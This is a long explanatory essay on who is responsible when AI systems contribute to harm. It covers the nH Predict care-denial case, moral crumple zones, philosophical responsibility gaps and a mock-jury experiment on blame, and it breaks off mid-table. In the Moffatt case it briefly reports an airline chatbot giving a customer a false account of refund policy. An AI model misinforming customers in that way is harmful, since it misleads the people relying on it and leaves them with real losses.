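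Staff don't always follow a default. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that workers followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection, then went back to doing what they wanted. A supply-chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. His complaint was reasonable, because a supply chain depends on people following the same plan. Ruth's bank has less need for uniformity, since lending to the nurse wouldn't disrupt anyone else's application.

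### The nH Predict estimates

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict. NaviHealth managed care after hospital stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its staff entered details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. nH Predict compared these with a database of 6 million earlier patients and produced an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

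The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days in a nursing home. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying for her stay. Medical notes from June 2019 show that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

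Two days before Walter's denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. The doctor's involvement doesn't show whether anyone would have reached that conclusion without the estimate.

### Two reviewers and a target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020, after Walter's denial. For each patient's stay, a case manager gathered the medical records, ran the program and recommended either more care or a denial. A physician then made the final decision. On paper, this is a stronger check than the one at Ruth's bank, because denying care required a second person's approval, whereas Ruth needs a second person only when she disagrees with the model.

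Former employees told Ross and Herman that both reviews were weaker in practice. Managers challenged case managers who tried to extend a stay beyond the predicted date, and questioned whether those who kept doing so needed retraining. In 2021 staff complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients whom case managers had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A NaviHealth manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

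In 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the program had estimated. In 2023 it cut this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had an estimate of 17 days, the 3% target would allow about 14 extra days in total, and the 1% target fewer than five. Under the 1% target, one patient who needed another week of antibiotics would put the case manager over the limit unless other patients left early.

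Managers, case managers and physicians could each honestly describe their own part in a denial as small. Because the target covered a group, managers could enforce it without ordering anyone to deny care to a particular patient. Case managers could say that the physician had the final word. Amber Lynch, whom NaviHealth fired in 2023 for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target, used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger. The physician could rely on the case manager's recommendation and the program's estimate.

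NaviHealth also gave case managers a document with arguments to use with nursing homes. If a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case manager could reply that the estimate came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The nurse then had to prove the patient was an exception. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

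UnitedHealth rejects the claim that it used the program, or encouraged employees to use it, to deny care. It says medical directors made the decisions using Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth says that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that it did not apply the target to individual patients' care.

This reply leaves open who decided, because a physician may have approved every denial while the target influenced which cases reached the physicians and what the case managers recommended. The evidence that the targets existed is strong, because Ross and Herman saw internal documents that set them out. How often the targets changed a decision is less clear, because that evidence comes mostly from a few former employees, many of them anonymous. Several of these employees thought the program was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

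Patients' appeals could have shown where the estimates were wrong. Lynch says her supervisor instead told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. NaviHealth says it wanted to learn about unresolved problems to improve its service. But if appeals count against a case manager, she has a reason to discourage them, and the company may hear about fewer of its mistakes.

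### The lawsuit over who decided

UnitedHealth stated in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. Patients and the families of deceased patients sued the company, alleging that it had used the nH Predict algorithm instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The case therefore depends largely on whether the staff and physicians or the algorithm made the decisions.

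In a joint filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs say the company forced nurses and physicians to follow the program's estimates precisely. The defendants say that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, will show that physicians, not AI, made the decisions.

During discovery, the plaintiffs asked for the names of all employees involved in issuing notices that ended coverage. UnitedHealth said this would mean identifying thousands of current and former staff. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court found the company's shorter list insufficient. It also ordered the company to name the members of its AI Review Board and hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement.

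The figure of "thousands" mainly reflects the number of patients and doesn't prove that nobody was in charge. Two people may have handled each denial, and the company may know who they were, but their names alone wouldn't show how free they were to disagree with the estimate. The court has ordered the disclosure of performance evaluations for staff who recommended care, and these may reveal more about that freedom.

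The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using the contractor NaviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but because UnitedHealth began using both together, the finding doesn't separate the program's effect from the contractor's.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The case was still at the pretrial stage in August 2026, when UnitedHealth Group gave notice that it wanted to change its formal answer to the claims (*Notice of Hearing on Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026).

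### Workers who explain what they didn't decide

Lee and colleagues found that AI systems played three roles in the jobs of the people they interviewed.

| Role of the AI | Who was interviewed | How decisions worked |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors | The AI flagged problems or suggested diagnoses, and the doctor decided |
| Arbiter | Five bank staff | The AI approved or refused loans, and the worker explained the result to the customer |
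| Manager | Five workers in scheduling, recruiting, marketing and supply chains | The AI's output was the expected course of action, and departing from it took justification |

The bank staff were in the most awkward position. One said that customers asked her, not the system, why they had been refused. Another had seen one friend's application succeed and another's fail, though their situations were very similar, and could only tell the second friend that he didn't know why. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical events or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed important context, but they could do little to add it or change the result.

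Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, where a worker still has to answer for a decision after the authority to make it has shifted to the AI. This is more precise than "nobody is responsible", because the customer does have a person to complain to, but that person can neither explain the refusal nor reverse it.

Ruth's bank would probably call its model an assistant, because she can reject its recommendations. Lee and colleagues would more likely call it a manager. In their study, doctors were expected to question the AI as part of their job, whereas workers in the manager group had to justify departing from it. The override form puts Ruth in the manager group. When the nurse asks why she was refused, Ruth is also in much the same position as the bank staff who worked with an arbiter.

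The scheduling systems also gave people fewer reasons to talk, and one crew member missed the contact he used to have with managers and other workers. Staff often learn from such conversations why a rule exists and when to make an exception. If officers at Ruth's bank stop discussing difficult files, each may assume that the odd treatment of parental leave has a reason that somebody else knows.

The study is small, and its examples of each AI role came almost entirely from one type of work. Lee and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the bank staff's problems came from the AI's role or from banking itself. They also didn't interview the executives who chose the systems, and those executives might have described the workers' authority differently.

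Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found something similar in a larger project, which studied banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years and was published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), they found that organisations expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions the workers hadn't made. Having to explain these decisions also tended to push workers into accepting them, unless they could keep learning from the people they explained them to.

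This suggests how explaining a decision can gradually weaken someone's authority to question it. If Ruth spends months giving customers the best available reasons for the model's refusals, she may get better at defending the model without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Research that follows workplaces for years is well suited to detecting such gradual changes.

### The moral crumple zone

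Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator can take most of the moral or legal blame despite having had limited control. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

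One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

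News reports in the following weeks focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had given them a misleading control room. Managers had ignored a filter problem that had been recurring for weeks, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. A presidential commission described these wider problems, yet wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

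An operator can therefore make a real mistake and still be in a moral crumple zone, if the blame is out of proportion to their control. Some criticism of Ruth would be fair, for example, but it would be unfair to blame her alone for the nurse's refusal.

NaviHealth's case managers only partly fit the idea. Families shouted at Lynch over denials that a physician had to approve, and she lost her job after missing targets that she thought ignored patients' needs. But the lawsuit is against the companies, and Ross and Herman's reporting focuses on executives, so case managers weren't the only ones blamed. The physicians could be more exposed to blame, because people may hold them responsible for wrongful denials if the company persuades the court that they made every decision. Whether that is fair will depend on how free they were to ignore the estimates.

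### Decisions spread across several agents

NaviHealth's process had one program and two reviewers. Newer systems use AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task with little supervision, so it is harder to find the point at which anyone decided. A 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of such a workflow. SmarterArticles, which summarises the paper, calls it a conceptual framework, so it explains how responsibility could be lost but doesn't measure how often this happens.

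*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how a decision gets spread across several AI agents. One agent receives a goal, divides it into smaller tasks and passes them to specialised agents. It checks their results, may hand out some of the work again, and combines the results into a final output. This means there is no longer a single event in which information goes in and a decision comes out.

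Suppose Ruth's bank replaced its model with agents like these. One reads the nurse's payslips and records three months of parental leave as "no salary". A second sees the missing salary and reports a break in employment. A third applies the bank's rule about breaks and recommends refusal. The second and third agents correctly handled the information they received. Ruth sees only the recommendation, so to find the mistake, somebody would have to go back through each step to the first, where the agent dropped the word "leave".

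The bank's managers may also disagree about who should do this. In the Wharton survey that Entrepreneur reported, business leaders split almost evenly among the employee who used the AI, that employee's manager and the firm's risk team. The leaders disagreed as a group, but each of their companies could still have a clear rule. If managers within one firm are this divided, though, each may expect another department to deal with a mistake.

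Some mistakes have an obvious starting point. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of an error in the instructions, the program sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee is the natural person to blame, but somebody else may have let an untested program email thousands of customers without a limit or a second check. That decision is easier to overlook because nothing went wrong on the day it was made.

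Software companies often assign responsibility to their users in advance. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service for AI agents that write software and found that they make users responsible for the output, however much the agent did by itself. The terms don't make users any better able to supervise what the agent does.

### Honest confusion and deliberate cover

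An organisation can lose track of who decided without anyone trying to hide it. Lee and colleagues found that companies often introduced AI to improve productivity or coordination, and that the workers' new role took shape only afterwards. The bank staff ended up having to explain refusals to customers without being given the reasons, because nobody had planned for those conversations.

Other organisations may find the confusion useful. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail, and 72% of the 29 who responded agreed. SmarterArticles quotes one of them, the software executive Amit Shah, as saying the phrase "autonomous decision maker" allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary." An article on AIhub argues that people can deflect responsibility by describing software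 that works independently as if it were a moral agent. These opinions are about how companies could behave and don't measure how many do.

A company can also deflect blame by saying that a human reviewed every case, which may be true even if the reviewer had two minutes per case and a target to meet. This claim is harder to challenge than one that blames the computer, because a person did sign off on each case.

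To tell confusion about who decided from an attempt to escape blame, an investigator would need to find out what managers knew and whether they said the same thing in private as in public. NaviHealth publicly called nH Predict a guide while holding case managers to within 1% of its estimates. This is evidence that its managers knew the estimates were more than a guide, but it doesn't prove that they wanted to escape blame. They may have sincerely believed that patients were better off at home, as an executive who oversaw NaviHealth publicly argued.

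An organisation can also find it convenient not to know its own record. Former and current employees told Ross and Herman that physicians rejected most of the requests for care that NaviHealth's rules sent straight to them. The company disputed this but said it did not know its denial rates. It may well not have known, but a company that tracked the length of patients' stays to within 1% could presumably have counted its denials.

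Accusations of scapegoating need the same kind of evidence. The Next Web says Amazon blamed staff for an AI agent's mistakes and laid them off, but the article doesn't identify the incident or give Amazon's account. Judging the claim would require knowing what the agent did, what access it had, who approved that access, and why the employees lost their jobs. An engineer who carelessly gave an agent too much access would deserve some blame, but one whose managers required them to use the agent and chose its permissions would be much closer to Elish's crumple zone.

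Honest confusion can also become a way to avoid blame. Before the nurse complained, the head of lending may not have known how the model treated parental leave. Her complaint gives him a reason to find out. If he learns about the mistake, leaves the model as it is and keeps telling refused applicants that a loan officer reviewed their file, he is using Ruth's signature to avoid answering for a decision that is now his.

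## Can there be harm for which nobody is responsible?

Once the head of lending knows that the model penalises parental leave, he is responsible for leaving it that way. It is less obvious who was responsible before anyone at the bank knew. Some philosophers argue that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap. Others think that someone is nearly always responsible, and that the difficulty is finding the responsible people or choosing among them. The nurse's case fits the second view better, but ownership drift can happen under either view.

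### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other products. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users learn from the operating manual what a machine will do, which gives them control over it, and they accept responsibility by switching it on.

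A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that a costly meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

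1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their makers and operators cannot predict or control everything they do.
3. The makers and operators are therefore not responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.
4. The machines are not responsible either.
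5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

Matthias says little in defence of the fourth step, because he is interested in the human side. He puts most of his effort into the second. In a program written line by line, every error is the programmer's, and somebody can find and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some mistakes to improve.

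He accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a NASA technician loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, in situations where people expect somebody to answer for the harm.

The nurse's case fails at the second step because the vendor or the bank could have discovered how the model treats parental leave by running a few invented applications through it, but nobody looked. The case would come much closer to a gap if the model had kept learning from each week's repayments and in April began to mark down applications with some odd combination of details that no reasonable test would have covered.

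Even then, Ruth had the payslips. Matthias dismisses having a human expert check every result because he thinks people build these machines for places where no expert is available. The bank does have an expert, but it gives her twelve minutes per file.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. People who release an unpredictable system know it will make some mistakes, even if they can't say which.

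Matthias partly anticipates this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as separate from responsibility for a particular failure. He also doubts that statistics help, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, a given lift may still fail.

But statistics do help to show whether it was reasonable to install the lift. Suppose the head of lending knew that the model wrongly refused three in every hundred good applicants, and gave them no way to appeal. He could have foreseen that people like the nurse would be wrongly refused, even if he could not have named her, and that seems enough to blame him. If he had tested the model carefully, found that it made fewer mistakes than his officers and set up a quick appeal, it would be much harder to blame him for the mistakes that remained.

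Some philosophers accept those remaining cases. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures that are nobody's fault if using AI reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person and keeps failures as rare as the technology allows. The condition about each person matters here because a model could make fewer mistakes than Ruth's colleagues and still concentrate them on people who have taken parental leave.

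Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is fair in hard cases, but it does less to excuse the bank, because testing a lending model on people who have been on leave is not an unusual precaution.

### Many hands and the computer as scapegoat

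The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described a different problem in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate her four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, and all four could appear in the nurse's case. "Many hands" is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome, as the engineers, the head of lending and Ruth did. "Bugs" are an excuse if the vendor says that all software has errors. The computer becomes a scapegoat if the bank tells the nurse that the system declined her. And the vendor has "ownership without liability" if it profits from owning the model but does not have to pay for the harm.

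On Matthias's account, even a perfect investigation would sometimes find nobody responsible. Nissenbaum's barriers can exist even when several people are responsible, but an outsider has trouble identifying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that a single error seldom explains something like a plane crash, so tracing the causes usually leads in many directions. The nurse cannot tell whether nobody is responsible or several people are, because she would get the same three polite letters either way.

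Many hands can sometimes leave a real gap too, because people who each do a reasonable job might still produce a bad result together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that this could happen in bureaucracies and companies long before machine learning. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI responsibility gap comes down either to many hands or to whether a collective can be responsible. If a bank can be responsible as a bank, it may owe the nurse an answer even when no employee did anything wrong.

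### Four kinds of gap

Philosophers can also misunderstand one another because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the nurse's case contains only some of them.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | The nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Probably no gap, because the vendor and the bank could have tested for the mistake |
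| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to other people | A gap, because Ruth knows only that the score was low |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Not relevant to a private bank, but it would be if a city used the model to allocate housing |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and who are able and motivated to do it | A gap, because nobody took on the job of checking how the model treats leave |

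Matthias wrote mainly about culpability. The other gaps can arise without a machine that learns, and some have little to do with technology. As an example of a gap in public accountability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in US state welfare systems. Their example of a gap in active responsibility is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is not her job.

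Someone can take the blame for a decision that nobody can explain. If the bank sacked the head of lending over the model's decisions, Ruth still couldn't tell the next applicant why the model had refused her application.

### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He builds on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Few people would blame the driver, but if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, the parents would have good reason to be appalled. Kiener concludes that the driver owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

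He calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they weren't careless and couldn't have foreseen the accident.

This challenges Matthias's first step. Matthias says that being responsible can mean having to explain oneself or being a fair target for blame, and that both depend on control. Kiener roughly agrees about blame, but thinks people can have to explain themselves even for things they didn't control. Many philosophers would disagree, because on the standard view people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgement, and the driver's accident doesn't. One could also say that decency requires the driver to speak to the parents even if he isn't responsible. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases and doesn't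 claim to have proved it.

If he is right, many people will usually be answerable for an accident involving AI. In one of his examples, Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up a car on which Dan has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash. One person's responsibility in this sense doesn't reduce anyone else's, although a bigger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer. The single slider that Nyilasy and colleagues used can't record this view.

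At the bank, the engineers, the head of lending and Ruth would all be answerable to the nurse. A supervisor who would have refused to sign an override if Ruth had asked would not be answerable, because Kiener excludes people who would have caused the harm only if somebody else hadn't caused it first. But if Ruth didn't ask because the supervisor always refuses, the supervisor would be answerable too.

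Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems too strong for many workplaces. It would not be arbitrary for the nurse to start with the head of lending, who chose the model and can change how the bank uses it. Kiener also allows that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the greatest responsibility first.

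A bigger limitation is that answering for a harm may involve very little. Ruth could phone the nurse, admit her part and apologise, and that might satisfy Kiener. It would fall well short of Ye's standard for owning a judgement, and the nurse would still not have a mortgage or an explanation of the score.

Kiener also asks why anyone would need blame once a fair system of answering for harm was in place, though he accepts blame where an inquiry uncovers fault. One reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest, is that people who can escape blame have less incentive to take care. For example, a vendor that only has to express regret may not spend much on testing.

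### Taking responsibility in advance

If there is a responsibility gap, perhaps someone can volunteer to fill it. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create such gaps, and asks whether certain people could take responsibility for the harm simply by saying so. He has argued that suitably placed people can. The philosopher David Enoch similarly claims that the lorry driver is not responsible straight after the accident but can and should take responsibility for it.

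The main objection is that saying "I am responsible" doesn't make it true. Kiener's later work offers a reply. If strict answerability exists, the speaker was already answerable, and the declaration gives other people permission to turn to them first, so the speaker isn't being singled out unfairly.

Someone could make such a declaration before any harm occurs. When the bank installs the model, the head of lending could announce that he will answer for every wrongful refusal. This could give the nurse someone to go to and give the head of lending a reason to test the model. It would not make him guilty of a mistake that no one could have foreseen, just as a host who promises to pay for whatever a guest breaks is not to blame for the breakage.

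The arrangement is much less attractive if the bank asks Ruth to make the declaration. She can't change the model, and she might lose her job if she refuses to sign. If she signed, she would be in a moral crumple zone that she had formally agreed to. Taking responsibility in advance therefore works best for people who have some power over the system and a real choice about whether to accept.

### The achievement gap

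Danaher and Nyholm (2020) describe a corresponding gap for credit in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. An achievement gap occurs when automation leaves people with less they can properly claim as their own, even though the work still produces something valuable. They call it a positive responsibility gap because the missing responsibility is the kind that earns praise.

On one account, the size of an achievement depends on four things: how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it by more than luck, how much effort or other commitment it took, and how voluntary it was. None of the four is enough to judge an achievement by itself. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but has spent years training for it.

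How much of the achievement people lose depends on how they work with the machine. Someone who designs a car and has robots build it keeps most of the achievement, but someone who follows a machine's plan, like a warehouse worker walking a route chosen by an algorithm, keeps much less. Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that technology can demand new kinds of effort, as when Uber drivers work longer hours and worry about their ratings. They reply that extra effort doesn't make for a greater achievement if the effort is arbitrary or goes into something less valuable.

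On this test, the baker's loan was a good result but not much of an achievement for Ruth, because approving it took her almost no effort. Overruling the model to help the nurse would have been an achievement, because it would have taken judgement and some courage.

An achievement gap fits the credit–blame asymmetry, but it doesn't mean that the AI has earned the missing credit. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs*, argue that credit, like blame, can belong to many contributors. They see images and texts made with AI as the work of a collective, which can include the user, the people whose work trained the system and even the system itself. They would divide the credit partly by asking how different the result would have been without each contributor, how much control each had and how original each contribution was. Someone who keeps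 revising until the picture matches a precise idea has a much stronger claim than someone who types "cat on a mat" and accepts the first picture.

By these criteria, Ruth deserves little credit for the baker's loan, because any officer who followed the model would have approved it. Some of the credit might belong to the engineers, or to the loan officers whose past decisions the model may have learned from, but nobody is likely to mention them at the quarterly meeting.

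### Blaming the AI as a clue

Most philosophers in this dispute would say that the nurse would be wrong to blame the software. Killoran and Park (2026), in their *PNAS* opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system can't be responsible, because it lacks intentions, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they argue that such blame can still be useful evidence about what went wrong.

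They distinguish three kinds of complaint. People who say they have no idea how the system reached its decision point to a lack of transparency. People who say they couldn't intervene point to an organisation that has given the system too much authority. People who say the system should never have been allowed to do something point to a breach of a moral or safety standard. In the mortgage case, the first complaint might come from the nurse, the second from Ruth and the third from a newspaper reader who thinks it wrong to penalise parents. An investigator who heard all three would have good reason to look at the refusal letters, the override form and how the model treats leave.

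The older objection is that blaming a computer lets people escape blame. If the bank says that an algorithm erred and that the vendor has corrected it, the public may lose interest before anyone asks why the bank never tested the model. Killoran and Park take this danger seriously and propose treating blame as the start of an inquiry into human decisions. Lima and colleagues' experiments offer them some support, since participants who blamed the machine blamed its developer no less.

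A regulator could use complaints about the model to find the people behind it, while a bank's press office could use the same complaints to learn which excuse the public will accept. Killoran and Park don't test whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right cause. The method would also miss cases where people don't know that AI was involved, such as when a refusal letter carries only Ruth's name.

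### Which kinds of drift need a gap

There is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody deserves blame for a harm, only if no reasonable test would have caught the mistake and everyone who built, chose and used the system took reasonable care. This can happen, but the standard is demanding, and a company that claims to meet it should have to show what it tested.

The claim that *nobody clearly answers* for a harm requires much less to be true. It can be true when the bank has no record of who approved the treatment of leave, or when several people are answerable and each leaves it to the others. It can also be true because someone is evading responsibility. In that case there is no responsibility gap, since the head of lending can evade a responsibility only if he has it.

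The same distinction applies to credit. If Ruth has earned less credit because the model did the work, there is an achievement gap. But credit can also shift to the model when there is no such gap. Suppose the model recommends rejecting a florist's loan, Ruth overrules it, and the florist repays early. If the bank's figures show only that the loan did well, the head of lending may praise the model for Ruth's decision.

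A real gap may also be temporary. If the mistake about parental leave had been impossible to foresee in April, the vendor and the bank might have had a good excuse for refusing the nurse. But they learned what to look for from her complaint, so they would not have that excuse if the model refused a teacher for the same reason in June.

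## Whom do the law and juries hold responsible?

An AI system is not a legal person, so the nurse could not sue the model over her refusal, and the model could not carry a share of the fault or pay compensation. Either a person or company is held responsible for its part in the harm, or the victim bears the loss. Courts and lawmakers usually look to the companies that made or used the system. Jurors are less predictable. In one experiment, some who had blamed an AI moved part of its share of the blame to the victim.

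### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) describes how he relied on the chatbot's suggestion that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

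Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", in a passage that appears in Daly's (2024) email thread on the case. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

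Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, which would have made the mistake partly his. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* puts the damages at C$650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

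The case has become famous, but it is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow law academics that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It was also an easy case, because one company ran both the chatbot and the website, and the answer was obviously wrong. The nurse's case is harder because it involves both a bank and a vendor, and the mistake is hidden inside a score.

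Some lawyers think existing law can handle harder cases too. Gervais and Nay (*The Phantom Agent*, 2026) point out that courts routinely infer intent or attribute it to someone without needing a report on anyone's mental state. They would treat an AI system as an agent without legal personality and attribute its conduct to the people or companies behind it. Herbosch (*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, 2025) argues that today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. In the nurse's case, the first approach points towards the bank, because the model was working on its behalf, and the second towards the vendor, because the product was faulty.

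### Where jurors put the AI's share

Jurors may not think about fault the way the law does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first learned a simplified legal test of fault covering carelessness, causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company providing it (the deployer) and the AI itself.

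About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. Participants blamed the AI much more often in the manuscript and data cases, where the company had helped cause the harm, than in the other two. Those who saw everyday AI systems as more human-like were not clearly more likely to blame it.

The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share shifts to the user or the victim instead of the company.

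In the manuscript case, an editor gave an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which revealed its contents. Three participants' answers show why the amount of leakage depends on how one measures it. All three initially assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

- One moved the AI's whole 15% to the company, which then had 55%. No blame leaked.
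- Another ended with 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor. These are almost exactly the original shares, scaled up to fill the gap.
- A third ended with 25% for the author, 30% for the company and 45% for the editor. The company's share fell, even though there was one fewer party to blame.

If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, blame leaked in both the second and third cases. On this measure, Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If scaling everyone up equally is acceptable, only the third case counts, and the figure falls to 26 of 95, or 27%. (The second measure leaves out two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, since there was nothing to scale up.)

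The 73% figure depends on a moral view about who should pay for an AI's mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues say they don't necessarily hold it. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people judge everyone else. But the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without learning that the AI was excluded, so some people may have changed their answers for other reasons. The measure also counts fairly small shifts. If the AI had 15% of the fault, a change of just over 1.5 points was enough.

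Not every participant divided the AI's share of responsibility among several parties. One who assigned it to the company wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." This resembles the old IBM line, but the participant also named who should be responsible instead of the machine.

### What one per cent of fault can cost

A small shift in fault can greatly change how much a victim recovers, depending on the American state. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury finds the victim 1% at fault. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share, leaving $99,000. The victim would recover nothing in a state that follows contributory negligence, which bars recovery for anyone with any fault.

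Many states have chosen a rule in between, under which victims recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. With a 50% cut-off, a victim with $100,000 in damages recovers $51,000 if 49% at fault and nothing if 50% at fault.

Another set of rules determines how much a victim can collect when one of the defendants can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only their own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault. For example, a victim with $100,000 in losses might be 1% at fault, while a penniless defendant is 98% at fault and a rich one is 1% at fault. The victim would collect $1,000 under proportionate liability and $99,000 under joint and several liability.

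The table applies these rules to the three participants' answers, assuming that the leak cost the author $100,000, the editor has no money and the state uses comparative negligence.

| Where the AI's 15% went | Author collects under proportionate liability | Author collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| All to the company | $55,000 | $90,000 |
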